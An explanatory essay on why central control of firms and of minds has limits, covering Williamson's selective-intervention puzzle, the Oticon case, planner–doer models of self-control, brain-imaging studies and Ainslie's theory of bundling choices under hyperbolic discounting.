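A scheduler does need a rule for choosing which task goes first. Taking turns is enough if the tasks are equally urgent. Otherwise, each task needs to signal its urgency on a common scale, as a ward might tell the desk that a patient needs surgery. If the signals are honest, the scheduler can rely on them as they are. If they might be exaggerated, it needs a safeguard, such as the cap in the model by Alonso and his co-authors.

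## Why does integration stop short of everything?

Central direction can restrain parts that exaggerate and coordinate parts that don't, so it is puzzling that it does not spread to everything. Suppose the publisher from the earlier example buys the printing business. The publisher could let the printer carry on as before and intervene only when doing so brings a net gain, such as when a rush job needs a new page size. The merged company would never do worse than two separate firms, and would sometimes do better. The same argument applies to every further merger, which implies that one firm would end up doing everything.

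Economists had long known that firms don't integrate everything. In 1921 Frank Knight remarked that writers often mentioned the diminishing returns to management but hardly ever analysed them. A common explanation was that an outside supplier can produce more cheaply because it serves many customers. Williamson rejected this in a 1985 chapter, republished in *The limits of firms* (Williamson, Kroszner and Putterman, 2009), because a firm that bought the supplier could tell it to keep serving those customers. The limit therefore had to come from how a merger changes people's behaviour.

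### Four promises

The publisher's plan is what Williamson called selective intervention, in which an authority overrides an otherwise autonomous part only when this brings a net gain. In his Nobel lecture, he lists four promises that the plan requires. The printer's case shows what can happen to each promise. Before the merger, the printer cleared $400 a day. Now the publisher owns the press, charges the printing department as much for it as the printer used to pay, and lets him keep the department's profit.

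- The publisher promises that the printer will go on keeping this profit. But the publisher also keeps the accounts, and by charging $300 more for wear on the press can cut the printer's $400 to $100.
- The printer promises to take good care of a press that he no longer owns. If he skips $100 of maintenance a day, his profit rises at once, while the damage may take two years to appear and is hard to trace to him.
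- The publisher promises to overrule the printer only when the company as a whole gains. The printer can't check whether a rush job was really urgent.
- The publisher promises to report honestly what each intervention earned and to pay the printer an agreed share. Again, the publisher does the sums.

Courts are unlikely to enforce these promises, and neither side has a reason of its own to keep them when it would gain by breaking them. The plan can fail even before a promise is broken, because expecting the other side to break one can be enough. Suppose the printer thinks of an improvement that would save $200 a day but take effort he values at $120. As an independent businessman, he would make it and be $80 better off. But if he expects the publisher to take half the saving through the accounts, he would get only $100 for that effort, so he doesn't bother.

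The company can respond by paying him a salary and supervising him. A salary removes his reason to neglect the press, but also much of his reason to improve anything. Williamson concludes that a merger cannot keep a market's strong incentives while adding a manager's control.

Authority also attracts lobbying. People spend time and ingenuity trying to sway decisions in their favour, and the company makes worse decisions because of the lobbying or the rules it adopts to prevent it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called these losses influence costs, as Jacques Crémer (2010) recounts in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*. Staff keep lobbying even if a manager refuses to listen, because they can foresee that when new information arrives halfway through a project, some interventions will be good for the company and the manager will want to make them.

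### How oversight reduces initiative

A superior's power to overrule can do harm even if she never lies about the accounts. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little to judge her subordinate's proposal will usually approve it, which gives him real authority. Her ignorance also gives him a reason to inform himself, because his knowledge affects the decision only when she has none of her own.

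Suppose the superior's best project is worth 100 to her. The subordinate's favourite is the same project 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and neither will choose at random because some projects would be disastrous. The superior learns which is which with probability *E*, and then picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes. To simplify the arithmetic, this example fixes *E* and assumes that learning takes her no effort, whereas in the full model she chooses how hard to look.

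The subordinate's favourite is worth 10 to him, and learning which it is with probability *e* takes him 5*e*² of effort. This effort benefits him only when she has learned nothing, so he chooses *e* to maximise (1 − *E*) × 10*e* − 5*e*², which gives *e* = 1 − *E*. Her average gain is 100*E* + 80(1 − *E*)*e*.

| Chance that she finds out (*E*) | Chance that he finds out (*e*) | Her average gain | Her gain if he always searched fully |
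|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 80 | 95 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The argument for one giant firm relies on the case in the last column, where more oversight always helps. Once the subordinate adjusts his effort, a superior who knows the answer half the time does worse than one who never knows it. She would like to promise not to use what she knows, but she will overrule him when she can see that his project is worth nothing to her and another is worth 100.

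Giving the subordinate the right to decide doesn't solve the problem in this example. If *E* is 0.5, he then searches a little harder and finds out 60 per cent of the time, but she loses the cases in which she knows better, and her gain falls to 68. Aghion and Tirole expect delegation mainly where a decision matters little to the superior and a lot to the subordinate, or where she can trust his choice.

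Being too busy to interfere can work better than promising not to. In their model, a superior does best to take on more subordinates than would be worthwhile if each addition left the others' behaviour unchanged, because her overload encourages them all to show initiative. They would not believe a promise to take her afternoons off, since she could always return to the office.

### Is selective intervention really impossible?

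Williamson's publisher manipulates the accounts, but Crémer argues that the puzzle has a solution even if the owner is benevolent. In older contract theory, the owner wrote a contract and had no further role. In every solution that Crémer examines, the owner stays involved and can't commit to a course of action in advance. In his own 1995 model, an employee works hard at first partly to prove that he is able. If the owner can observe his ability directly, she will think well of him even after a poor result, so the employee has less reason to work hard, even though the owner acts in good faith. The model still contains a conflict of interest, however, because the employee dislikes effort.

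Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that the problems Williamson cites, such as neglected machines and doctored accounts, make a merger costly but don't show that a manager can never usefully step in. Williamson's comparison also assumes that courts enforce promises between firms reasonably well. Where courts are weak, promises within a company might be more reliable than promises between firms. Foss is right that "impossible" is too strong, since many companies delegate decisions successfully. The weaker claim, that the power to intervene has a cost even when nobody uses it, is enough to explain why firms stop growing.

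Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran made a more radical criticism in 1996, arguing that control can breed the opportunism it is supposed to curb. Employees who feel distrusted become less cooperative, and managers respond by watching them more closely. A manager who watches all the time also can't tell whether people would behave well unwatched, and so never learns whom to trust. If this is right, opportunism is partly a result of hierarchy, and Williamson can't treat it simply as a reason for having one.

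But more intervention does not always do harm. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes a study he did with Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock in a large European financial company. They surveyed 528 units in 48 functions, such as IT and personnel, across 13 countries. Units carried out the company's strategy better in functions where people thought headquarters intervened often. Foss suggests that frequent intervention becomes predictable and makes priorities clear, whereas rare intervention is confusing. This evidence comes from one company and concerns carrying out a strategy, whereas Aghion and Tirole's subordinate stops looking for new ideas.

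### Oticon's spaghetti organisation

Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, tried to run a market inside a firm. Its share of the world market had fallen from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent in 1987. *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss 2001) describes how Oticon's chief executive, Lars Kolind, responded in 1991 by abolishing the departments at headquarters. Under what he called the spaghetti organisation, any employee could propose a project and choose which projects to join, and project leaders negotiated pay. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved the projects and reviewed them every three months.

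The company soon developed new products in half the time, and its revenue rose from 477 million kroner in 1991 to 1,087 million in 1996. But the committee often stopped projects it had approved, or changed who worked on them. It wrote no general plans, because it expected them to go out of date. Project teams lobbied its members for high priority, because a high priority made it easier to attract staff. In 1995 employees vented their frustration at a meeting the company had announced as "Take shots at top management!"

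From 1996 Oticon restored several layers of management and adopted a policy of not interfering with projects it had approved. The company became more hierarchical, but its managers interfered less. Foss suggests that extra layers can help senior managers keep such a policy, because they know less about each project and would have to overrule everyone in between.

Foss considers the committee's interventions the most likely reason for the retreat, but he also reports that about 70 projects were running at any time, nobody tracked the hours people had promised to each, and staff could leave a project whenever they found a better one. He thinks better routines could have fixed these simpler problems. IMD's *Untangling spaghetti* (2014), a business-school case study, instead attributes the retreat to fragmentation and rising costs as the company grew, followed by the failed launch of an expensive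 product and the arrival of a new president. Foss worked mainly from published accounts, with two interviews in 2000. He makes a good case that the managers found it hard to leave projects alone, but a weaker case that their interference ended the experiment.

### Promises to a habit

A mind seems to manage selective intervention every day. A woman drives home by her usual route while planning dinner, and pays attention to the route only at the turn-off for the pharmacy. What psychologists call executive processes keep such a goal in mind and override habits. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these processes have formal authority over the driving throughout, while habit has real authority for most of the journey. If she is too busy thinking about dinner, she drives straight home out of habit.

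The printer and the publisher had to trust each other's promises. The table lists the counterpart of each promise when an executive process oversees a habit.

| Promise in a merger | Counterpart in a mind | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The part keeps its earnings | A habit grows stronger when its own actions succeed | The habit gets credit for a success that the override produced |
| The part takes care of shared assets | A runner's habitual stride spares her knees | The damage appears only months later |
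| The authority intervenes only for a net gain | The executive process leaves a well-practised movement alone | A golfer thinks about her swing and spoils it |
| The authority reports and shares the gains | None, because the whole body benefits | There is nothing to divide |

The problems in the last column are all errors that can occur without bad faith. The printer stopped making improvements because he expected to lose the proceeds, but a habit has no expectations about how the executive process will treat it. A drive such as hunger is even less likely to weaken when ignored, since someone who ignores her hunger at lunchtime will normally be hungrier by the evening.

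Learning could still produce a similar loss. If a driving instructor takes the wheel at every difficult bend, the learner gets no practice at them. Similarly, a habit that develops only through the results of its own actions would stay weak wherever an executive process kept taking over. Ghoshal and Moran's point about watchful managers also applies, because an executive process that always steps in gets no evidence of what the habit would have done.

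### Could an arbiter inspect or rewrite its parts?

By inspecting the mind's parts, its arbiter might come closer than any judge or accountant to the costless, fully informed arbiter that Williamson thought could make such promises hold. But partial inspection can be worse than none. If a part behaved like the subordinate in the numerical example, an arbiter would have to know the answer more than three-quarters of the time to do better than if it knew nothing. An arbiter that always knew the answer would not need the part's knowledge, but it would have to contain that knowledge itself, which brings back the homunculus problem.

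Rewriting the parts would be more effective. The publisher can't set how hard the printer tries, but an arbiter that could alter a part directly could make it search fully, whatever happened. The arbiter would then get the gains in the last column of the example, where more oversight always helps, without any promises. This might fail with a part that could foresee the rewriting and, unlike a habit, plan to withhold information. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's will keep information from her, because it would help her to overrule him.

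An arbiter would have limited attention even if its parts obeyed it completely. While checking one part, it couldn't check another as carefully, and before rewriting a part, it would have to work out what that part should do instead.

Checking also takes time, and Aghion and Tirole show that a superior should check less when a decision is urgent. Suppose that acting on a part's proposal is worth 80 per cent as much as the best action, and that the animal gains nothing until it moves. Suppose also that the arbiter is equally likely to find the best action at any moment while checking, and needs one second on average. Each extra second of checking gives up 0.8 of a second's full benefit, but it also gives the arbiter a chance to gain the missing 0.2 for every second that remains. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while more than four seconds remain, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The arbiter should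 let the hands catch a ball without checking, but it has time to check a choice of route before an hour's walk.

Finally, an arbiter that works from summaries can destroy knowledge that the summaries leave out. A baker's hands may adjust to the feel of the dough in ways she can't describe. If an arbiter rewrote that skill to follow the recipe, the bread might get worse, and its summary wouldn't explain why. Kolind gave Oticon's employees so much freedom for a similar reason. He wanted to use what they knew, and the old hierarchy had shelved promising projects.

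Limited attention, delay and lost knowledge could therefore stop central control from spreading even in a mind whose parts had no interests of their own. To find out whether lost initiative also matters, researchers could train an animal or an artificial network on two sets of tasks, mixed together, and override it in only one set. If overriding merely takes away practice, learning should slow only in that set. If it weakens the part's incentive to learn, learning should slow in both, provided the part can't predict which kind of task is coming.

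## Does self-control work like a manager supervising workers?

Some economists have modelled a person who struggles with temptation as a small firm, with an authority that oversees the other parts. One puzzle they tried to explain was the Christmas club, an account that American banks used to offer to people saving for presents. For many years these accounts paid no interest, while ordinary savings accounts paid interest and let customers withdraw money when they liked. According to standard economic theory, nobody should have wanted a Christmas club. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, suggested that people chose one because it stopped them from spending the money. Richard Thaler later won the Nobel prize for economics, partly for this work on self-control (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017).

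### The planner and the doers

The model divides a person into one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer decides how much to spend in its own period and cares only about that period. The planner spends nothing but cares about the enjoyment of all the doers. Without control, the first doer would spend everything the person had and borrow against all her future earnings.

The planner can prevent this with a rule that limits what a doer can spend. Or it can leave the choice to the doer and change the doer's incentives, for example through guilt. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt makes a doer want to spend less only by making its spending less enjoyable.

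Suppose a woman has $300 to last three days. Each day's doer gets 20√*c* units of enjoyment from spending *c* dollars, and the planner wants the largest total over the three days. Guilt that takes away one unit for every dollar spent makes a doer stop at $100, because each further dollar adds less than one unit of enjoyment. The last day's doer needs no guilt, because only $100 is left. The planner could instead put $100 in an envelope for each day.

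| Method | Enjoyment on days 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 346, 0, 0 | 346 |
| Guilt | 100, 100, 200 | 400 |
| Envelopes | 200, 200, 200 | 600 |

Envelopes work much better here, but they fail when an unexpected dentist's bill arrives. Shefrin and Thaler compare this problem to one in a bank. An owner who approves loans himself uses both a credit score and an interview, because the interview improves his decisions. If he hires a loan officer who is just as good at judging applicants, he may drop the interviews, because the officer doesn't keep the profits and could become careless or favour his friends. A compromise is to decide the clear cases by score and leave the borderline ones to the officer.

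People adopt similar compromises, such as never borrowing except for a house or a car. Such a rule would explain why many students turned down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, even though they could have made a sure gain by putting the money in a savings account. The rule costs them some money, but it means they don't have to resist each temptation to borrow.

The comparison with firms comes from agency theory, the study of how owners can get managers to act in the owners' interests. The published version of *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) draws on work by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who helped found that theory. Agency theory assumes an owner who already has a manager, whereas Williamson asked whether there should be a common boss at all. The planner–doer model therefore can't explain why a mind would have a planner.

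In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz described self-control without a manager. He treated a person as a succession of selves, each of which might try to restrict the next one's choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Shefrin and Thaler objected that people also feel torn at a single moment, as when someone reaches for a cigarette that she wishes she didn't want. Their objection is a good reason to divide the person into parts that exist at the same time, but not to put one of those parts in charge.

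### Paying for restraint

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), Fudenberg and Levine made the cost of control more precise. In their model, a patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each living for one period. Both enjoy the present in the same way, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so reduces the pleasure of both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best.

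Suppose a slice of cake gives 10 units of pleasure now but is worth only 6 overall, counting its later effects, while a salad gives 4 now and is worth 9 overall. Choosing the salad means forgoing 6 units of present pleasure. If self-control reduces the value of the choice by *g* for each unit forgone, the salad is worth 9 − 6*g*. The agent resists the cake only if this is more than 6, so *g* must be below 0.5.

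| Cost of control (*g*) | Value of the salad when there is cake | Choice | Gain from removing the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | Salad | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | Salad | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | Cake | 3.0 |

The middle row shows why people who resist temptation may still want to avoid it. This agent eats the salad whether or not the cake is available, but would give up to 1.8 units to have the cake taken away.

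Although the model has two players, Fudenberg and Levine prove that it reduces to a single agent with a cost of self-control. A short-run self acts only once and has no future to bargain over, so the long-run self can predict exactly how it will respond. The long-run self can therefore get any action it wants by making the least costly change of preferences that produces it. The result is the same as if one agent had subtracted the cost of control from each option and then compared them. In the example, that agent picks the option with the highest overall value plus *g* times its present pleasure. Fudenberg and Levine write that their model could equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems.

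The model predicts that a person will spend a small amount of cash won unexpectedly at a nightclub, but save most of the same sum if it arrives in her bank account. At the bank, where there is nothing to buy, the long-run self can decide without effort how much cash to carry. At the nightclub that evening, the short-run self spends all of that cash and any small win too, because saving the win would take more effort than it was worth. With $300 in her pocket and a control cost of 0.05, she would spend all of any win up to $15. But a single agent who found restraint unpleasant would do the same, so this behaviour wouldn't show that one part of her mind was supervising another.

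### A contest with nobody in charge

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had described temptation in 2001 without dividing the person at all. They studied how someone ranks menus before having to choose from them. If the ranking meets certain conditions, the value of a menu is

max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*)

Here *u* is what an option would be worth if it were the only one available, and *v* is how tempting it is. In the cake example, *u* is the overall value and *v* is *g* times the present pleasure. When *g* is 0.3, the salad has the larger *u* + *v* (10.2) and the cake has the larger *v* (3), so the menu is worth 10.2 − 3 = 7.2, as in the table.

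Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, obtained the same value from a contest between two equals, neither of whom can direct the other. Their planner and doer each spend effort on influencing the parts of the brain that control movement, much as interest groups lobby a government, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The planner cares about *u* + *v* and would gain 1.2 units from the salad, while the doer cares only about *v* and would gain 1.8 from the cake. Each side's effort is proportional to what it stands to gain, so the person chooses the cake 60 per cent of the time. The person's average payoff is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6, which is again 7.2.

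The same ranking of menus can therefore come from a supervisor who always enforces the salad at a cost or from a contest that the cake usually wins. At the table, a person with a fixed cost of control always eats the salad, while under the contest the person usually eats the cake and sometimes the salad. But a person's cost of control may vary from day to day, so an inconsistent eater could fit either model.

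### Working more in order to consume more

In these models, the planner knows how much the doer would enjoy each option. Brocas and Carrillo removed this assumption in 2008. In their model, only the impatient brain system knows how valuable a pleasure would be at the moment. The forward-looking system can impose any rule without effort, unless the rule depends on that information.

Suppose a woman can take a plain holiday this year or a lavish one that costs five more days' pay. Each day of work takes one unit of effort, and savings earn 10 per cent a year. If she pays for the lavish holiday by working more next year, the extra work takes 5.5 units. In half the years she badly needs a break, and the lavish holiday is worth 8 units more to her than the plain one. In the other years it is worth only 4 more. The planner therefore wants her to take the lavish holiday only when she needs the break,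 and to work as much as possible this year because her earnings will gain interest.

The impatient system feels this year's work and this year's holiday, but not next year's work. So if this year's workload were fixed, it would always choose the lavish holiday. The planner can instead offer it a choice between the lavish holiday with a full workload and the plain one with five days less work. The impatient system will then choose the lavish holiday only in a year of need, when it is worth the five extra days of work.

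| Arrangement | Average gain over a plain holiday with full work |
|---|---|
| The planner knows the need | 1.25 |
| The lavish holiday requires five more days' work | 1.00 |
| The lavish holiday every year | 0.50 |

The second arrangement is slightly worse because she gives up the interest on five days' pay in ordinary years. A planner with full knowledge would have had no reason to link her work this year to her holiday. Brocas and Carrillo derive this link for more general preferences and sum up the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". They find that a cap on consumption is best if the impatient system also wants a pleasure more than it will enjoy it.

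Many people reward themselves for hard work, but that doesn't establish that a planner lacks information. Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that their model could produce the same pattern without hidden information. When wages are high, the long-run self wants more work, and allowing some extra spending may make that work easier to enforce.

### Does willpower run out?

Fudenberg and Levine also considered a cost of control that rises faster as a person has to resist more. They based this partly on a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, in which people memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. About three in five chose the cake when the number had seven digits, and about two in five when it had two. Memorising the longer number seems to have left people with less capacity for restraint.

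A rising cost can make a person's choice depend on options they don't take. Suppose the cost is a tenth of the square of the present pleasure forgone, and the options now also include a frozen yoghurt that gives 7 units now and is worth 7.5 overall.

| Menu | Salad | Yoghurt | Cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and yoghurt | 8.1 | 7.5 | – | Salad |
| Salad, yoghurt and cake | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Yoghurt |

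Adding the cake makes the salad much harder to choose, so the agent compromises on the yoghurt. An agent that ranked foods on one fixed scale would never switch from salad to yoghurt because cake had become available. But the switch doesn't require two selves, since a single agent would also make it if more tempting options made self-control harder.

The other support for the view that self-control gets harder with use was ego depletion, the idea that earlier effort uses up a limited supply of self-control. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues had hungry students eat radishes while chocolate biscuits sat in front of them. These students then gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, whereas students who had been allowed the chocolate lasted about 19. A 2010 review of 198 such tests put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

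The ego depletion effect almost vanished when many laboratories jointly tested it using methods fixed in advance. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations across 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 people. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. Defenders reply that the tasks may have been too mild to tire anyone. That is possible, but the original experiments often used short tasks too.

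The failures are less damaging to the dual-self model than they may seem. Ego depletion concerns the effects of earlier effort, whereas Shiv and Fedorikhin's participants had to remember the number while they chose. A manager with limited attention would struggle to do two jobs at once even if she never got tired.

### One value system or two?

If the planner and the doer are real parts of the brain, a scanner might show them at work separately. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) reported such a separation in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. Fourteen people chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, worth $5 to $40 and available between the same day and six weeks later. Some areas linked to reward, including the ventral striatum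 deep in the brain, were more active when one option was immediate. Areas at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe were active whatever the delay. When people chose the later reward, these frontal and parietal areas were relatively more active.

Immediate rewards are also usually worth more to people than delayed ones, so a single system that responded to value could produce much of this pattern. Kable and Glimcher tested that possibility in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007). They scanned ten people who chose between $20 now and a larger sum later, and worked out from each person's choices how much the later sum was worth to that person. Activity in the supposedly impatient areas, including the ventral striatum, rose and fell with that value, which would not have happened if those areas responded only to immediate rewards.

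Later results are mixed. In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), people looked at rewards without choosing between them, and activity in the ventral striatum and nearby reward areas did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. This supports a special response to immediate rewards, although people who had nothing to decide may have ignored the difference. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024) combined many brain-scanning experiments and found that the areas active when people chose the sooner reward largely overlapped with those that tracked value. No area was consistently active when people chose to wait. These findings favour a shared value system over an impatient doer with separate machinery, and they provide little evidence for a planner.

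### Looking for the planner

A planner might still influence a shared value system. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned 37 dieters as they chose foods they had already rated for taste and health. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, tracked how much people wanted each food. It reflected both health and taste in the 19 dieters with good self-control, but only taste in the other 18. Part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people resisted temptation, and seemed to adjust the value signal like a manager telling a worker to take health into account.

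Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the study with 80 people and a plan published in advance. They confirmed that the ventromedial area tracked how much people wanted a food. As before, it reflected health ratings in people with good self-control but not in the others, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The original study had not reported a direct test of that difference. Only six people met the original definition of good self-control, so the researchers loosened it slightly, and still only 15 qualified.

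Scholz and colleagues found no reliable sign of extra activity in the dorsolateral area when people with good self-control resisted. The original method seemed to show the effect because it picked out the most responsive point in that area for each person. But when they applied the method to white matter, the brain's wiring, which should have no such role, they found a similar effect. The effect is therefore more likely to be a product of the method than evidence that the area acts as a manager.

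Experiments that disturb a brain area offer better evidence, because they can show that the area affects choice. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. One would expect this result if the area normally overruled an impatient system, but also if the two sides competed as in Bénabou and Pycia's contest, where weakening the planner makes the person more likely to eat the cake even though neither side values it differently.

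*The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) used magnetic stimulation on an area further back in the brain, and the results suggest that this area helps people wait by focusing their attention on what will happen to them in the future. An area that did this would be more like an adviser than a manager.

The hierarchy in these models is therefore an assumption. In slides for an early version of their paper, Brocas and Carrillo listed conflict and unequal information as findings from neuroscience, but described the vertical hierarchy as a modelling choice with "no evidence yet". Experiments since then have shown that brain areas can influence self-control, but not that one of them has authority over the others.

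The planner in these models also foresees every doer's response, weighs present against future pleasures, designs rules and is never tempted itself. It is close to the perfectly rational person of standard economics, which brings back the homunculus problem. The doers explain why people give in to temptation, but the models don't explain how the planner became so wise or why the doers have to obey it.

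## Can self-control come from bargaining with no one in charge?

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has worked since the 1970s on a theory of self-control that needs no planner. He calls it picoeconomics because it applies economics to units smaller than a person. These units are interests, such as an interest in getting drunk tonight or in staying sober this year. An interest is a set of behaviours that obtain a certain reward, and it survives only as long as the reward keeps coming. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2003) compares the mind to a marketplace, where whatever promises the most reward at a given moment wins. He rejects the usual picture of a self that runs the mind as a chief executive runs a corporation.

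At any moment, a person's interests are in a contest rather than a market, because the losing interest gets nothing for giving way. Bargaining becomes possible over time because the interest that wins tonight may lose tomorrow. A person who wants a plan to last therefore has to make it attractive to her future selves.

### Why people change their minds

Ainslie's theory starts from the way people and animals discount delayed rewards. The present value *V* of a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is

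V = A / (1 + kD)

where *k* measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola. Suppose that *k* is 1 per day, and that a woman can have either 60 units of reward on a certain day or 100 units a day later. Five days beforehand, the 60 is worth 60/6, or 10, and the 100 is worth 100/7, or 14.3, so she plans to wait. Once the 60 is available immediately it is worth 60, while 100 tomorrow is worth only 50, and she takes the 60. Her preference reverses half a day before the 60 arrives, although she has learned nothing new.

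Standard economic theory uses an exponential curve, on which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. If the value halves each day, the woman still prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow, by 60 to 50. But she also preferred the 60 five days earlier, by 1.9 to 1.6, so she never planned to wait for the 100.

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, reviews experiments in which pigeons and people reverse their preferences as a reward comes closer. In one of his early experiments, pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent a later temptation.

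Many economists prefer a formula by David Laibson, which discounts rewards exponentially with delay and also reduces the value of any reward that isn't immediate by a fixed fraction. It explains why someone who has sworn off dessert gives in when the trolley arrives. But people who would choose $50 in one year over $100 in three often wouldn't choose $50 in four years over $100 in six. Laibson's formula can't explain this reversal, because none of these rewards is immediate.

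However, in recent studies of adults' financial decisions, exponential curves fitted about half the participants better than hyperbolic ones, as Ainslie (2021) acknowledges in *Willpower with and without effort*. He replies that children and animals discount hyperbolically, so these adults presumably learned to compensate. That is plausible, but it means that patient adults can't be evidence against the theory.

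### Choosing for several occasions at once

Suppose the woman faces the same choice every five days and has to make five of these choices at once, taking either the 60 every time or the 100 every time. The table shows what each reward is worth to her on the first day.

| Day of the choice | 60 on that day | 100 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.00 | 50.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 14.29 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 8.33 |
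| 15 | 3.75 | 5.88 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Total | 82.06 | 83.05 |

The larger rewards now have the higher total value, about 83 to 82. She prefers to wait in the last four choices because they are still distant, and together those preferences outweigh today's temptation. Four choices in total would not quite be enough.

Bundling makes no difference to someone who discounts exponentially. If value halves each day, the four extra choices raise both totals by about 3 per cent, to 61.9 for the smaller rewards and 51.6 for the larger ones. The ratio stays at six to five however many choices she adds.

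Laibson's formula can produce the switch too. If it halves the value of every delayed reward and discounts no further, bundling two choices is enough, because the smaller rewards are worth 60 + 30 = 90 and the larger ones 50 + 50 = 100. A bundling effect is therefore evidence against the exponential curve, but it doesn't favor the hyperbola over Laibson's formula. Ainslie objects that Laibson's formula gives a strong effect only for people who are already patient about the distant future, and that a theory of self-control ought to explain how they became patient.

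### How one choice becomes a test case

In ordinary life nobody makes the woman choose for all five occasions at once. She could take the 60 today and resolve to wait on the other four. That plan would be worth 93 to her, more than either total in the table. People put off starting a diet until tomorrow for the same reason.

Ainslie thinks experience teaches people to distrust such resolutions. The woman can't be sure what she will want in five days, so she treats today's choice as evidence of what she will do then. If taking the 60 would convince her that she will always take it, she no longer believes in the plan worth 93, so she waits. A personal rule, such as never drinking alone, enforces itself in the same way, as long as she expects one breach to ruin it.

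If waiting today guarantees that she will keep waiting, she holds out only if she thinks a lapse has at least a 91 per cent chance of making her give in on all four later occasions. With ten choices instead of five, a 61 per cent chance is enough.

Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are the same person at successive times. In a single round, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Players who expect many more rounds may cooperate to keep the other side cooperating.

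At a conference in 2003, Ainslie asked his audience to imagine a game show in which he went along the rows and each person said either "defect" or "cooperate". A defector would get one euro. A cooperator would get ten cents, and so would everyone else in the room. Cooperating would therefore cost a player 90 cents, and would pay only if it led at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Each person plays once, so nobody can punish a defector, but those who come later see what she did and expect less from cooperating. (When Ainslie and two colleagues tried the game for real money with recovering addicts, social pressure mattered more than the payments.)

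Ainslie's main evidence that people treat choices as precedents is a thought experiment. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Resisting then seems pointless. If the angel says she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. Ainslie concludes that her choice matters only while her future is in doubt, and that it matters as a precedent. But the angel's promise also rules out any physical effect of the cigarette on her later choices, such as nicotine reviving the craving. The thought experiment shows that she cares how today's cigarette will affect her later smoking, but it doesn't show whether that effect would come through her expectations or her body.

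### When personal rules fail

A single exception is worth more to the woman than keeping the rule, so she has a reason to look for one. An alcoholic may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then perhaps that her birthday or Saturdays don't either. Ainslie thinks rules work best when they have an obvious boundary, like the one between some alcohol and none. Dieters have no such boundary, because they have to eat something. He reports that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop drinking, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison fits his theory, but dieting is also harder because hunger tends to increase as people lose weight.

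A lapse lowers the person's confidence in her rule, which makes the next lapse more likely. To protect the rest of the rule, she may stop trying to follow it on one kind of occasion, telling herself, for example, that she has to smoke after meals. Or she may avoid noticing the lapse, because the rule stays credible to her if she doesn't know she has broken it.

A rule can also become too rigid, because the stakes that make it strong also make it hard to relax when that would be sensible. If every meal is a test of character, the person stops caring how the food tastes and replaces subtle judgements with things she can count, such as calories. Ainslie links this rigidity to miserliness, anorexia and compulsive personality disorders.

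### Do people and rats wait longer for bundles?

In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each of their students preferred to a larger later one. Some students then made this choice five times, some days apart, while others chose once for all five occasions. Far more of those who chose once took the later payments. The result was the same with slices of pizza.

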